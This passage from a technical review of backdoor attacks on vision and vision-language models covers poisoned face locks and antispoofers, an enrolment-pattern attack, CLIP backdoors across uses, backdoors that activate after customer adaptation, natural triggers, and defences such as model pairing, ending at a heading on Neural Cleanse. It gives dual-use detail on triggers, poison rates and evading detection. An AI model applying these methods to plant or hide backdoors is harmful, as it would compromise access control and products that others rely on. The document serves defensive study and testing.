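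The patch's survival rate was only 1.2%, but this rate counts how often two different people match, and the clean extractor rarely matches different people because of a patch. The most obvious attack with this backdoor doesn't need such a match, so the rate is the wrong measure for it. An attacker could hold up a photo of an enrolled employee with the patch on it. If the photo fooled the antispoofer, the extractor would be right to match it to the employee. In the same system, the extractor rejected 3.3% of genuine pairs, so if the patch didn't disturb the match, the attack would succeed about 0.993 × 0.433 × 0.967 ≈ 42% of the time. The office should therefore test a backdoored antispoofer with photos of enrolled people as well as with all-to-one attempts.

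An attacker may not need to add a visible trigger. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) used one spoof, a face shown on a screen, as the trigger. They hid features of that picture in photos of live faces, which looked almost unchanged and kept their correct label, "live". The antispoofer learned to associate the hidden features with live faces, and so could accept the spoof as live.

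In tests of two antispoofing methods on two video datasets, the backdoor attack's success depended heavily on the combination. It succeeded 100% of the time in two of the listed cases and 43% of the time in another. These cases used injection rates of 50% to 80%, far above the 10% poison rate that Le Roux and colleagues used for their visible triggers. Someone could reach these rates by providing most of the live faces, but not by slipping a few pictures into a supplier's training set.

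Iwamatsu and colleagues say that the antispoofers' ordinary accuracy hardly changed, which makes the attack difficult to notice. That is true of one of the two 100% cases, where the average error rate went from 2.56% to 1.98%. In the other, it rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, which a careful developer would probably notice. That antispoofer had trained only on printed photos and had never learned to recognise screens, which may have made the attack easier.

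### An attack that only needs enrolment

The office could buy a clean model and still have a similar problem. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe an attack called FIBA, in which an insider enrols while wearing a printed pattern over part of the face. Anyone who later wears the same pattern can pass as the insider. FIBA is not an injected backdoor as this report uses the term, because the attacker alters only the enrolled picture, not the model.

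The attack works because extractors rely on small areas of the face, especially around the eyes and nose. Chen and colleagues covered parts of the face in 1,000 pairs of photos, each pair showing two different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The FIBA pattern hides the features that distinguish people and puts the same artificial features on everyone.

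The attack succeeds far more often when the insider enrolls wearing the pattern. The researchers computed a pattern on one extractor and tried it on five others. When both the attacker and the insider wore it, the extractors matched 92% to nearly 100% of pairs, compared with less than 1% without it. They also computed a pattern for the attacker alone, with the insider enrolled normally. In the worst case, that pattern succeeded 0.2% of the time, while FIBA succeeded 97.8% of the time on the same extractor and photos.

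Printed patterns worked better on some commercial products than on others. Five volunteers tried to pass as each of five enrolled people, which made 25 attempts per product. Two face recognition services accepted 23 or 24 of the attempts, and three others accepted between 2 and 15. Three access devices that check whether a face is live accepted 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 attempts. (The paper gives the first as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) The attackers could adjust the pattern's position up to three times.

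When the attackers wore a face mask as well as the pattern, all three devices accepted all 25 attempts. Chen and colleagues explain that the face mask hides the remaining features, so the device can use only the pattern. A test with face masks and a blank patch in place of the pattern would show how much the pattern contributes. This test would be worth running on a lock that accepts people in face masks, even if nobody suspects the supplier.

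FIBA also shows that a planted backdoor may add little. The computed mask that Le Roux and colleagues tried on clean extractors, described earlier, was a FIBA pattern. In the system from the first table, its survival rate was 23.6%, slightly higher than the patch backdoor's 19.8%. Planting a backdoor for this kind of mask didn't raise the rate, which was 19.7%. Poisoning helped mainly by letting the attacker use a much smaller and less conspicuous pattern.

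Chen and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by retraining an extractor to tell people apart even when their faces all had the same disturbance added. At first this made triggered faces less similar. But as training went on, ordinary accuracy fell sharply, and the similarity rose again because the extractor had become too poor at recognising faces to separate the attackers.

A simpler precaution is to supervise enrolment. Both FIBA and an all-to-one backdoor require an insider to enrol with the pattern, so a receptionist can ask employees to take off stickers and unusual glasses before taking their picture. This doesn't help against a backdoored antispoofer, which can let in someone holding a photo of an employee who enrolled normally.

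### Removing suspicious identities during training

A supplier can also try to stop the extractor from learning a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues did this with early identity pruning, a method that repeatedly drops the person the extractor recognises best. It removed the backdoor in all five extractor designs, and the attack success rate was zero after the first 3,000 batches. The pruned extractors recognised ordinary faces about as well as normally trained ones.

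The paper's text is a more reliable guide to the method than its pseudocode. The text describes removing the best-recognised identity, but the pseudocode contains "arg min", which selects the one with the lowest accuracy. A developer who copied the pseudocode would remove ten people the extractor recognised poorly and probably leave the backdoor in place.

The method also depends on training from scratch. If an attacker poisons the further training of an extractor that already recognises faces well, as in the main experiments, many real identities will have high accuracy from the start, and the poisoned one might not be among the first ten pruned. Pruning doesn't suit an attack with no single poisoned identity either, such as one that spreads the triggered photos over fifty people.

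Le Roux and colleagues also recommend large training sets with a limit on the number of photos per person. In a set of five million photos with at most 500 of each person, for example, one poisoned identity could make up no more than 0.01% of the set, the poisoning rate at which their patch backdoor failed. An attacker could again try to get around the limit by using several identities.

### Comparing two models

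A second extractor can check the lock's extractor while it is in use. Unnervik and colleagues call this model pairing. Both extractors process the same photo, and a program compares the results. Their embeddings aren't directly comparable, because each extractor arranges faces in its own way, so a small extra layer translates one into the other's form:

e′ = W·e + c

Here e is the embedding from one model, e′ is its translation, and W and c are numbers that the layer learns from ordinary photos. About 13,000 faces without identity labels were enough to train the layer, which took seconds. If e′ is close to the second model's embedding of the same photo, the models agree about the face. If a trigger moves the first model's embedding towards a victim's and leaves the second model's unchanged, the models disagree and the system can raise an alarm.

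The method requires the embeddings but not the weights or the training data, and the system has to run two models for every visitor. The office could use it only if the lock outputs embeddings, not just a decision to open the door.

The false alarm rate depends on how much agreement the system requires. Unnervik and colleagues tested pairs of clean models on photos containing their trigger patterns, which should not have caused an alarm. When the threshold was set to reject 1% of ordinary photos, the pairs raised false alarms on 0% to 4.2% of the patterned ones. When it was set to reject 5%, the range was 13% to 31%. At an office with 300 entries a day, even the 1% setting would cause about three false alarms a day from people wearing nothing unusual.

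Le Roux and colleagues say at least one of the paired models must be known to be clean. Unnervik and colleagues say this isn't necessary and that they could detect backdoors even when both models had one. But the two models must not have the same backdoor. If two suppliers bought photos from the same poisoned source, both models could respond to the trigger in the same way and agree on the wrong answer.

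The experiments covered one-to-one backdoors, with a specific impostor and victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect pairing to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but they didn't test it. Their expectation seems plausible for a small patch, which barely affects a clean extractor. It is less clear for a wave or a FIBA pattern, because these also change clean models' embeddings, and two fooled models may not disagree enough to raise an alarm.

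## Does a result carry over when the same model is used in another way?

A door lock uses its face extractor only to compare two faces, but many other vision products share a single pretrained model and use it in very different ways. CLIP is the best-known example. Its image encoder and text encoder share one embedding space, so a photo of a dog is placed near the words "a photo of a dog". One company may train a damage detector for parcels on CLIP's image embeddings, while another uses CLIP to search a photo library with typed requests. If both downloaded the same backdoored copy, a trigger test of the parcel detector may reveal little about the search engine.

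### Specifying a test before running it

A product can read three things from CLIP: the embedding of an image, the embedding of a text, or a score for how well the two fit. The score for image x and text t is

s(x, t) = γ · cos(θ)

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings and γ is a scaling factor learned in training. To classify a photo, a program can score it against "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a ship" and so on, and pick the caption with the highest score. To search a library, it scores every photo against the request and sorts them.

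Xiang and colleagues built an audit framework called DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation) to compare backdoor tests across such uses. Before measuring anything, the tester has to fix five things:

- the output that the product reads, which is one of the three above;
- the way the trigger enters, such as a patch on the photo or a nonsense word in the search request;
- the target event, such as a certain label winning or a certain photo coming first in the results;
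- the test population, meaning the images, requests and lists of candidates used;
- the reference condition, if the result is a difference from a clean state.

The target event determines the measure. For a classifier, it is the ordinary attack success rate. For a search engine, it can be the share of searches with the trigger in which one of the attacker's photos comes first, minus the same share for clean searches.

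Some triggers can't be tested in every use of a model. For example, a parcel detector that accepts only photos can't take a nonsense word as input. Xiang and colleagues mark such a test "not applicable" and leave it out of any average. Scoring it as zero would wrongly suggest that the model had resisted the attack.

### Five backdoors in several uses

They then reproduced five published backdoors in one version of CLIP and changed only how they used each model, not its weights. Most of the test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of object. The table gives the share of cases in which the target event happened. Two research groups named their attack BadCLIP, so the table adds the lead author's name.

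| Backdoor | Classification by captions | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |

The first three backdoors almost always worked in both kinds of classifier and almost never in retrieval. Xiang and colleagues conclude that an attack's success in the test it was designed for is weak evidence that it will work when the model is used in other ways.

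They attribute the drop to retrieval bypassing the poisoned image encoder, but this can't fully explain it, because retrieval also runs the photos through that encoder and classification by captions uses the same image-text score. How the trigger enters and what counts as the target event must also matter, and their specification for retrieval allows a trigger in either the image or the text. Suppose someone uploads a triggered photo to the library. If the backdoor makes "a photo of an airplane" the highest-scoring of ten captions for that photo, the photo could well turn up when people search for airplanes. A company that accepts uploads should test this case before it relies on the 0.0001 figure.

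The 1.0000 in the last row is also doubtful as a result for image embeddings alone, because this backdoor needs a specially trained text prompt as well as the image trigger. The score probably comes from a test that supplied both, since Xiang and colleagues list that as the attack's own test.

### Finding the poisoned half with a branch swap

When a backdoor works in one use and not in another, it helps to know which encoder contains it. The CLIP comparison described earlier replaced only the image encoder. In a full branch swap, the tester combines each encoder of the poisoned model with the other encoder of a clean one and repeats the same test. For BadEncoder, the four combinations gave these success rates:

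| | Clean text encoder | Poisoned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image encoder | 0.0988 | 0.0988 |
| Poisoned image encoder | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

Replacing the text encoder changes nothing, while replacing the image encoder brings the success rate down to the level of guessing. The full effect of the backdoor is 0.9998 − 0.0988 = 0.9010, and the poisoned image encoder produces all of it:

(0.9998 − 0.0988) / 0.9010 = 1

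The same calculation for the text encoder gives (0.0988 − 0.0988) / 0.9010 = 0. Xiang and colleagues attribute a backdoor to one encoder only if the full effect is at least 0.05, that encoder accounts for more than 70% of it, and its share exceeds that of the next explanation by at least 20 percentage points. The minimum effect matters for ToxicTextCLIP, where the four results ranged from 0.0009 to 0.0013 and the formula would attribute half of a negligible difference to each encoder.

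Adding ToxicTextCLIP's trigger to a search request didn't help the attacker, even though the attack poisons captions and so might be expected to put a backdoor in the text encoder. In one test, which re-sorted a fixed list of candidates, the share of searches with the target in first place fell from 98.5% to 96.0%. That test could hardly have shown an increase, because the target was already first in nearly every search. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which CLIP selected one picture from each of 1,005 groups. The poisoned model selected the target in 13.6% of the groups, compared with 38.4% for the clean model.

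Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, a backdoor in the text encoder. When the trigger word comes before a request for cars, the model treats it as a request for airplanes. In a search of 5,000 everyday photos and captions, the trigger raised the share of searches that returned an airplane first by 52.5 percentage points. In another test, CLIP chose among images made by an untampered generator, and the share of airplanes chosen rose from 24.8% to 100%. A test that used only CLIP's image embeddings found a success rate of 0.17%, so a team that tested by sticking patches on photos would have missed this backdoor.

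A branch swap requires a clean model whose embeddings are compatible with the poisoned model's. This condition held here because every model started from the same published weights. The audit covers one size of CLIP, and the main comparison uses only CIFAR-10, so results could differ for larger models or other image datasets. The rule for locating backdoors gave a clear result for four of the six models and agreed with the other tests each time, but one of those four was BadTextTower itself.

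### Backdoors that disappear, survive or appear after adaptation

Developers often adapt a pretrained model before they use it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, planted backdoors in image classifiers and then reused the classifiers inside object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew a box labelled "banana" around the trigger. Seven standard attacks succeeded between 82% and 99.99% of the time in the classifiers, but no more than 9.4% of the time in the detectors, where most succeeded less than 2% of the time.

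Liu and colleagues kept the poisoned pretrained weights fixed and trained only the new parts of the detector, so adaptation hadn't erased these backdoors. The new parts didn't turn the old response to the trigger into a box labelled "banana". The backdoors might still have had other effects that this measure wouldn't count, such as hiding a real object.

An attacker can also prepare for the new task. Liu and colleagues designed a trigger with banana-like textures and trained the classifier on pictures showing only the trigger. This backdoor succeeded 88.2% of the time in the detector, although they poisoned only 0.1% of the training images. A supplier that tested only the standard attacks would have concluded that reusing the model in a detector makes it safe.

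As noted earlier, a basic backdoor mostly disappears if the developer retrains every layer. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided this by computing a trigger that the clean model already places near pictures of the target class, then training the model to strengthen the link between the trigger and that class. The developer's own pictures of the class help preserve the backdoor during retraining. The backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time on most of the six tasks they tried.

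A backdoor can also be inactive until the customer adapts the model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026, *BadBone*) studied visual prompt learning, in which the customer leaves the weights unchanged and learns a frame of coloured pixels to put around every image. The frame adapts the model to a new task, and some of the model's original outputs now stand for new classes, such as "automobile". Yang and colleagues acted as a dishonest supplier, alternating between learning a frame, as the customer would, and training the model to respond to a small white square when the frame was present.

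With a ResNet50 network, the square worked on 97% to 99% of images after adaptation, depending on the task, compared with 11% to 23% for clean models adapted in the same way. Yang and colleagues report that before adaptation it worked on 0.10% of images, the same as for a clean model.

Someone should repeat the measurement before adaptation, because a related result is implausible. The backdoored ResNet50 misclassified about 28% of ordinary photos, but its reported error rate with the white square added was 24.16%, exactly the same as the clean model's. The two other networks' error rates with the square also matched those of their clean versions exactly. A white square is unlikely to improve a model's accuracy, so the researchers may have tested the clean models twice by mistake.

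Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports no record of this attack in deployed systems. It also says scanners missed the backdoor because it was dormant when they ran, but Yang and colleagues ran the three detection tools on models they had already adapted. Two tools flagged none of the six models, and the third reliably flagged only the two built on one particular network. Scanning again after adaptation is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough.

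Accuracy on ordinary pictures might give the customer a better clue to a backdoor. On one task, the adapted ResNet50 scored 91.0% with the backdoor and 51.6% without it, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored version on similar pictures. An honest supplier could achieve the same improvement, but the customer should ask the supplier how it raised the accuracy.

The attack also depends on the supplier guessing the customer's task and on the customer assigning the old outputs as the supplier recommends. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with photos of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79% of the time. But the model recognised only 11.5% of ordinary pictures, little better than guessing, so no customer would have kept it.

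### New kinds of picture and typed questions

The pictures may change even if the task stays the same. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues tested the effect of such a change on OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style, poisoned 5% of them, and tested the trained model on ordinary photos. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

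| Trigger | Trained on expressionist pictures | Trained on realist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Warping | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Liang and colleagues score each change by dividing the success rate after it by the rate before it, with a maximum of 1. The patch scored 0.08 and 0.14, which implies that it had worked almost every time when the training pictures were in their original style. They think the model failed to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. The failure was easy to undo, since the patch generally kept working when a tenth of the training pictures were in the original style. The score is useful for comparing triggers, but it can't replace the success rates, because an attack that works 2% of the time before and after the change scores 1.

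If a model also accepts typed questions, an attacker can put a trigger in the text as well as in the image. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at a poison rate of about 1%. The table shows the success rates (%) for two of the attacker's aims: making the model refuse to answer, and making it add chosen text to an otherwise normal answer.

| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Added text, LLaVA | Added text, Qwen |
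|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text in the question | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Small patch on the image | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture blended over the image | 97.3 | 64.3 | 93.5 | 29.9 |

A tester who tried only the patch at this poison rate would have judged both models hard to poison. Even at 5%, the patch's success in LLaVA depended on the attacker's goal. It made the model refuse 99.3% of the time but describe a picture of the attacker's choice only 59.5% of the time.

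Some attacks in *BackdoorVLM* put a trigger in both the image and the question during training. In one of them, LLaVA refused every time when both triggers or only the text trigger were present, and never with the image trigger alone. Testing only the two triggers together would suggest that a person could set off the backdoor by holding something up to a camera, when they would have to type something.

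### Which tests to repeat

A stamped-trigger test is cheap enough to repeat after every change to a product. What the team should vary depends on the change:

- If the product reads a different output from the same weights, the team should write a new specification and try triggers through every input that an outsider can influence. With CLIP, this includes search requests and uploaded photos.
- If someone has fine-tuned the model or added a learned frame, the team should test the finished product. The right reference is a clean model adapted with the same data.
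- If the task is new, the team should choose new target events, and more than one of them. For a detector, these would include missing objects as well as invented ones.
- If the camera, the lighting or the style of the pictures has changed, the team should collect new test images from the new setting.

A supplier that runs planted-backdoor tests should put the poisoned copy through the same adaptation as the real model and include attacks designed to survive it. Retraining the office lock's extractor to recognise people in face masks counts as fine-tuning, so after such an update the office should repeat its sticker tests with newly taken photos and with people both with and without masks.

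## Do models that nobody tampered with respond to triggers?

Models that nobody tampered with do respond to triggers. The clean face extractor matched most pairs of strangers when both faces had a sine wave across them, and researchers have found patches and filters that push ordinary image classifiers towards a chosen answer. They disagree about how strong these natural backdoors are compared with planted ones, and about whether "backdoor" is the right word.

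### A definition that ignores intent

Tao and colleagues made the main case in 2022. They compare backdoors to security holes in software, which a malicious developer can plant but which often come from honest mistakes. Their definition therefore doesn't depend on how the weakness got into the model. It has four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Adding the trigger makes the model give the target answer.
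- The same trigger, or the same rule for producing one, works on most of the inputs under attack.
- The trigger doesn't change what a person would say the picture shows.

The last condition allows visible triggers, since a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. A program can't ask a person about every image, so Tao and colleagues limit how much the trigger may change the image. They limit the number of pixels a patch can change, and how much a filter can change the features that a separate network computes from the image.

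### The search through 56 models

Tao and colleagues took 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide and looked for natural counterparts in models that other people had trained and published. They had 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer programs. For each target label t, their program looked for the trigger that gave the lowest average value of

L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (s/β)^b

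Here g(x) is image x with the trigger, L measures how far the model's answer is from t, s is the size of the change and β is the limit on it. The other letters are settings, with b greater than 1. If k = 1 and b = 10, a trigger half the permitted size gives (s/β)^b ≈ 0.001, while one 50% over the limit gives about 58. So the program can use most of the permitted change with little penalty, but the penalty rises steeply beyond the limit.

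For patches and blended pictures, g is the stamping formula described at the start. For warps and filters, the program turns the image into a list of features, alters them with a layer of adjustable weights, and turns the result back into an image.

The best-known result comes from VGG16, a pretrained network that PyTorch distributes. The search found a patch about 22 pixels wide, which covered 0.9% of a 224-pixel-wide image. It made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The patch found for a deliberately poisoned ImageNet model, which Tao and colleagues used for comparison, covered 4.6% of the image.

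The next table gives trigger success rates for 20 models that classify small CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The researchers computed most kinds of trigger from only 100 images, then tried them on the whole test set.

| Natural trigger | Average (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95 | 99.86 | 100.00 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 95.53 | 73.45 | 99.60 |
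| Patch | 88.31 | 75.89 | 95.54 |
| Blended picture | 86.39 | 61.34 | 99.91 |
| Sine wave | 68.65 | 39.32 | 86.31 |
| Colour filter | 67.99 | 29.51 | 94.41 |
| Warping | 31.50 | 18.90 | 46.38 |

The researchers tried five or six target labels per model and the table reports the best, so these figures are favourable. The first row also may not count as a backdoor. If half of a car picture shows an aeroplane, a person might not call it a car either, so it may not meet the fourth condition. Warping hardly worked, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it has no natural counterpart.

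The earlier comparison, 315 natural backdoors against at most 65 for existing scanners, can also be misread. Those scanners found only patches, so the gap doesn't mean that they missed four out of five patches.

### Causes and a partial remedy

Tao and colleagues think natural backdoors come mainly from the training images. They computed triggers on three classifiers at once and tried them on five others trained on the same images. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, even though the classifiers had different designs. Tao's team suspects that all the classifiers had learned the same superficial features of the images.

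The design of the network mattered less, although triggers computed on one family of designs usually worked better within that family. Training settings mattered even less. Retraining a network with smaller batches lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked about half the time.

This is only indirect evidence about the training images, because the experiment didn't compare networks trained on different images. Universal adversarial perturbations also carry over between networks, so some of the transfer may come from how image classifiers work in general. A more direct test would keep the design and settings fixed and change the training set.

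The proposed remedy is to retrain the model on natural triggers. During retraining, a program keeps computing new triggers against the current weights, and the model learns to give the right answer despite them. The table shows the success rate of each kind of trigger for one CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Patch (%) | Half of another picture (%) | Filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
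| Original | 93.07 | 94.99 | 100.00 | 47.56 |
| Retrained on patches | 91.04 | 26.93 | 100.00 | 35.93 |
| Retrained on feature changes | 92.02 | 82.12 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Each kind of retraining helped mostly against triggers like the ones it used. Retraining only on patches would lower a model's accuracy by two points, and the model would still respond to filters.

### Patches on clean traffic-sign models

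The TrojAI programme reached a more cautious conclusion. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11, where the planted triggers included small coloured polygons on the signs. The testers wanted to know whether clean models would respond to optimised patches of the same form. They adapted the software that had produced the training pictures so that their patches were processed almost like the real triggers.

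They tried three sizes in each of two positions, on images 256 pixels wide:

| Size | Top right corner of the picture | On the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 48 pixels wide | 50–75% of the sign |
| Medium | 32 pixels wide | 35–50% of the sign |
| Small | 16 pixels wide | 5–15% of the sign |

Only the small patches on the sign matched the planted polygons. For each attack, the testers picked one sign type at random and optimised a patch to make the model misread that sign type in a consistent way. They repeated this five times per model from different starting points.

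Large corner patches had a high success rate on both clean and poisoned models, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Medium corner patches did slightly worse, and small ones typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did better than small ones in the corner, and on some poisoned models they succeeded more than 80% of the time.

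Those high scores arose because the search had found the planted backdoors again. If a type of sign already had a planted trigger, 73% of the high-scoring patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of them also looked like it. Once the testers removed patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models gave similar results, and no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time. (TrojAI's final report states this limit for the removed patches instead of the remaining ones, apparently by mistake.) The planted triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time because the testers had built them to be reliable.

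The testers also replaced the optimised patches with a black square, random noise and a picture of an unfamiliar sign. In the corner, black and noise had no effect, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than an optimised patch. On the sign itself, black worked best of the three, presumably because it hid part of the symbol. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%, though black sometimes did better. The optimised patches therefore worked partly because of their content, not just because they covered something up.

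Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are in effect a different class of attack from natural ones, but that natural triggers can still be strong enough to worry about.

### Why the two results differ

The measurements disagree less than the conclusions do. TrojAI's corner patches covered 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.4% of the picture. Tao and colleagues accepted any natural patch no larger than the injected one, which covered 4.6% in their ImageNet example. By that standard, even TrojAI's large corner patches, which worked well on clean models, would count as natural backdoors. TrojAI used a narrower test that covered only small patches on the sign.

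The constraints on the patches also differed. In the VGG16 search, the program could choose the patch's shape, position and colours, and it worked directly on the finished image. TrojAI's patch had to sit on the sign and keep working after the software added effects such as rain and fog.

Another difference is adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image fool it less easily. TrojAI's sign classifiers were trained this way at various strengths, while the models in the main survey by Tao and colleagues were not. When Tao and colleagues separately tested adversarially trained ImageNet models, patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time at the weaker settings. At the strongest setting, the search found no patch within the size limit, but that model classified only 56% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 76% for a normal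 model.

The attacks' different aims probably don't explain why TrojAI's figures are lower. TrojAI's patches only had to fool the model about one type of sign, which should be easier than getting pictures of every class assigned the same label, as the VGG16 patch had to do. In the CIFAR-10 survey, patches succeeded 94.5% of the time when they had to make the model mistake one class for another, and 88.3% of the time when they had to work on all classes.

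It is unclear how much each of the other differences contributes, or whether traffic signs are harder to disguise than everyday objects. Running both searches on the same clean models would help answer this.

### Clean models that detectors misjudged

TrojAI's testers studied natural backdoors because software that searches for triggers may report a clean model as poisoned if the model responds to a trigger. They took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most of the first 12 rounds, and 126 of 1,730 (about 7%) over all 12, although some of the rounds used language models.

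The patch experiment couldn't show whether natural backdoors cause false alarms, because it used Round 11, where only one model out of 108 produced a false alarm.

To see what the misjudged models had in common, the testers compared them with 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. In round 4, the six misjudged models had unusually strong adversarial training. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues say they haven't established a cause.

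The adversarial training result is puzzling because Tao and colleagues found that strong adversarial training made small natural patches harder to find. If natural patches were causing the false alarms, models with strong adversarial training should have set off fewer alarms. The detectors may have been reacting to something else about these models.

### A score for harmful features

Some natural triggers are ordinary objects. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts aerial photos by type of site. Many schools in its training pictures have a soccer field and few military bases do, so the model learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. A military that knew this could disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field on it, without tampering with the model.

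To measure such a weakness, they compare how often the model is wrong with and without the feature, for sites of the same true class:

effect = P(error | field, base) − P(error | no field, base)

Suppose the test set has 40 bases with a soccer field, of which the model misclassifies 18, and 100 bases without one, of which it misclassifies 15. The error rates are p = 0.45 and p′ = 0.15, so the effect is 0.30. A difference this large could still be chance in a small sample, so they divide it by its expected random variation:

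score = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here n and n′ are the sizes of the two groups, and p* is their combined error rate, 33/140 ≈ 0.236. The score is 0.30/0.079, or about 3.8. If the field made no difference, a score beyond 2 in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time. Each group needs at least five errors and five correct answers, so a test set with only eight bases that had a field couldn't be scored.

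The subtraction isolates the effect of the field only if bases with and without one are otherwise alike. Bases with fields might be larger or closer to towns, and the model might be responding to those differences instead. To address this, Reese and colleagues assume that such attributes are independent of one another.

That assumption looks weak in their own trial. They trained a model on satellite pictures of about 60 kinds of site and scored the effects of time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 had a score of −14.3. A band of map zones from 30 to 60 degrees east had a score of −15.5, which means the model made fewer errors inside the band. Many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time. If the pictures' timestamps use a single worldwide clock, the hour partly reveals the location, and the two scores could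 reflect the same effect.

The testers also tried many time windows and kept the one with the largest score. This inflates the score, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a score of 14. They left for later work whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent result in vision involves a trigger that got into a training set by accident. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained a CLIP model on captioned pictures from the web and looked for pictures whose embeddings were unusually isolated from their neighbours. Among them were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the collection.

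The researchers suspected that the repetition had worked like poisoning, so they searched for a pattern that would make the model connect any picture with the cake caption. They found one that worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures. A similar search on a published OpenCLIP model found a pattern that worked 98.92% of the time.

The cake is repeated often enough to matter. In the same study, a planted patch worked every time at a poison rate of 0.01%, a third of the cake's share. The explanation is less certain for the OpenCLIP model, because its developers used a different, larger collection than the one containing the 798 copies. The strongest test would be to remove the cake pictures, retrain the model and repeat the search.

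Results are more modest for models that read computer code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for variable and function names that act as triggers, and they call natural backdoors prevalent. But the names' success rates ranged from about 1% to 74%, depending on the task and model, and a name that works 1% of the time is barely a backdoor. Planted triggers came close to 100% on the task of spotting faulty code. Like Tao and colleagues, Chen and Sun's team found that the training data mattered more than the training settings.

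They also found that in the deeper layers of a poisoned model, inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while in a clean model, inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary ones. If the same is true of image models, a defender who looks for separate clusters would miss natural backdoors.

### The dispute over the name

Some researchers would say none of these are backdoors. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, argue that a backdoor trigger should work only after someone has manipulated the model. If a clean model responds too, the pattern exploits an existing weakness, as a universal adversarial perturbation does. They also argue that some planted "backdoors" in published work owe much of their success to triggers that would fool a clean model anyway.

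Tao and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that a universal perturbation, as originally defined, has no chosen target label and changes the pixels only slightly, so it can't describe patches, warps or the other triggers in their survey. This is true of the original definition, but the idea extends easily to a universal adversarial patch with a chosen target, which would describe the VGG16 patch perfectly. Natural backdoors are therefore a broader category than universal perturbations, but the reply doesn't establish that they are a different kind of thing.

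Another reply, from Chen and colleagues, is that universal perturbations are artificial, while natural triggers come from features of the training data that the model wrongly learned to rely on, and the trigger search only reveals them. This fits the birthday cake and the soccer field well. It also fits one of their own examples, in which renaming a variable to "filename" moved insecure code from sixth to second place in code search results. That word appears in 3.66% of the programs in their collection.

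That explanation fits some of the other triggers poorly. One trigger, a string of five words joined by underscores, made a model pass faulty code as sound. Of the roughly 27,000 programs in the relevant collection, only two contain one of those words and none contain another, so it is hard to see how the model could have learned to rely on that string from the data.

Reese and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by writing "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" suggests that somebody meant to do harm. The choice of word affects how testers report their results. By Tao and colleagues' definition, the VGG16 patch is a backdoor because it works, but Wang and Zhao's definition requires a tester to try the pattern on a clean model before calling it a backdoor.

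## Can these tests find a backdoor that someone has hidden?

A trigger search can find a crudely planted backdoor in an image classifier and sometimes identify the object that triggers it. It does much worse against backdoors designed to avoid it, and no test can rule out every possible backdoor. The best-known search is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. Later methods still build on it, and its weaknesses prompted much of the later research.

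### Looking for a suspiciously small pattern

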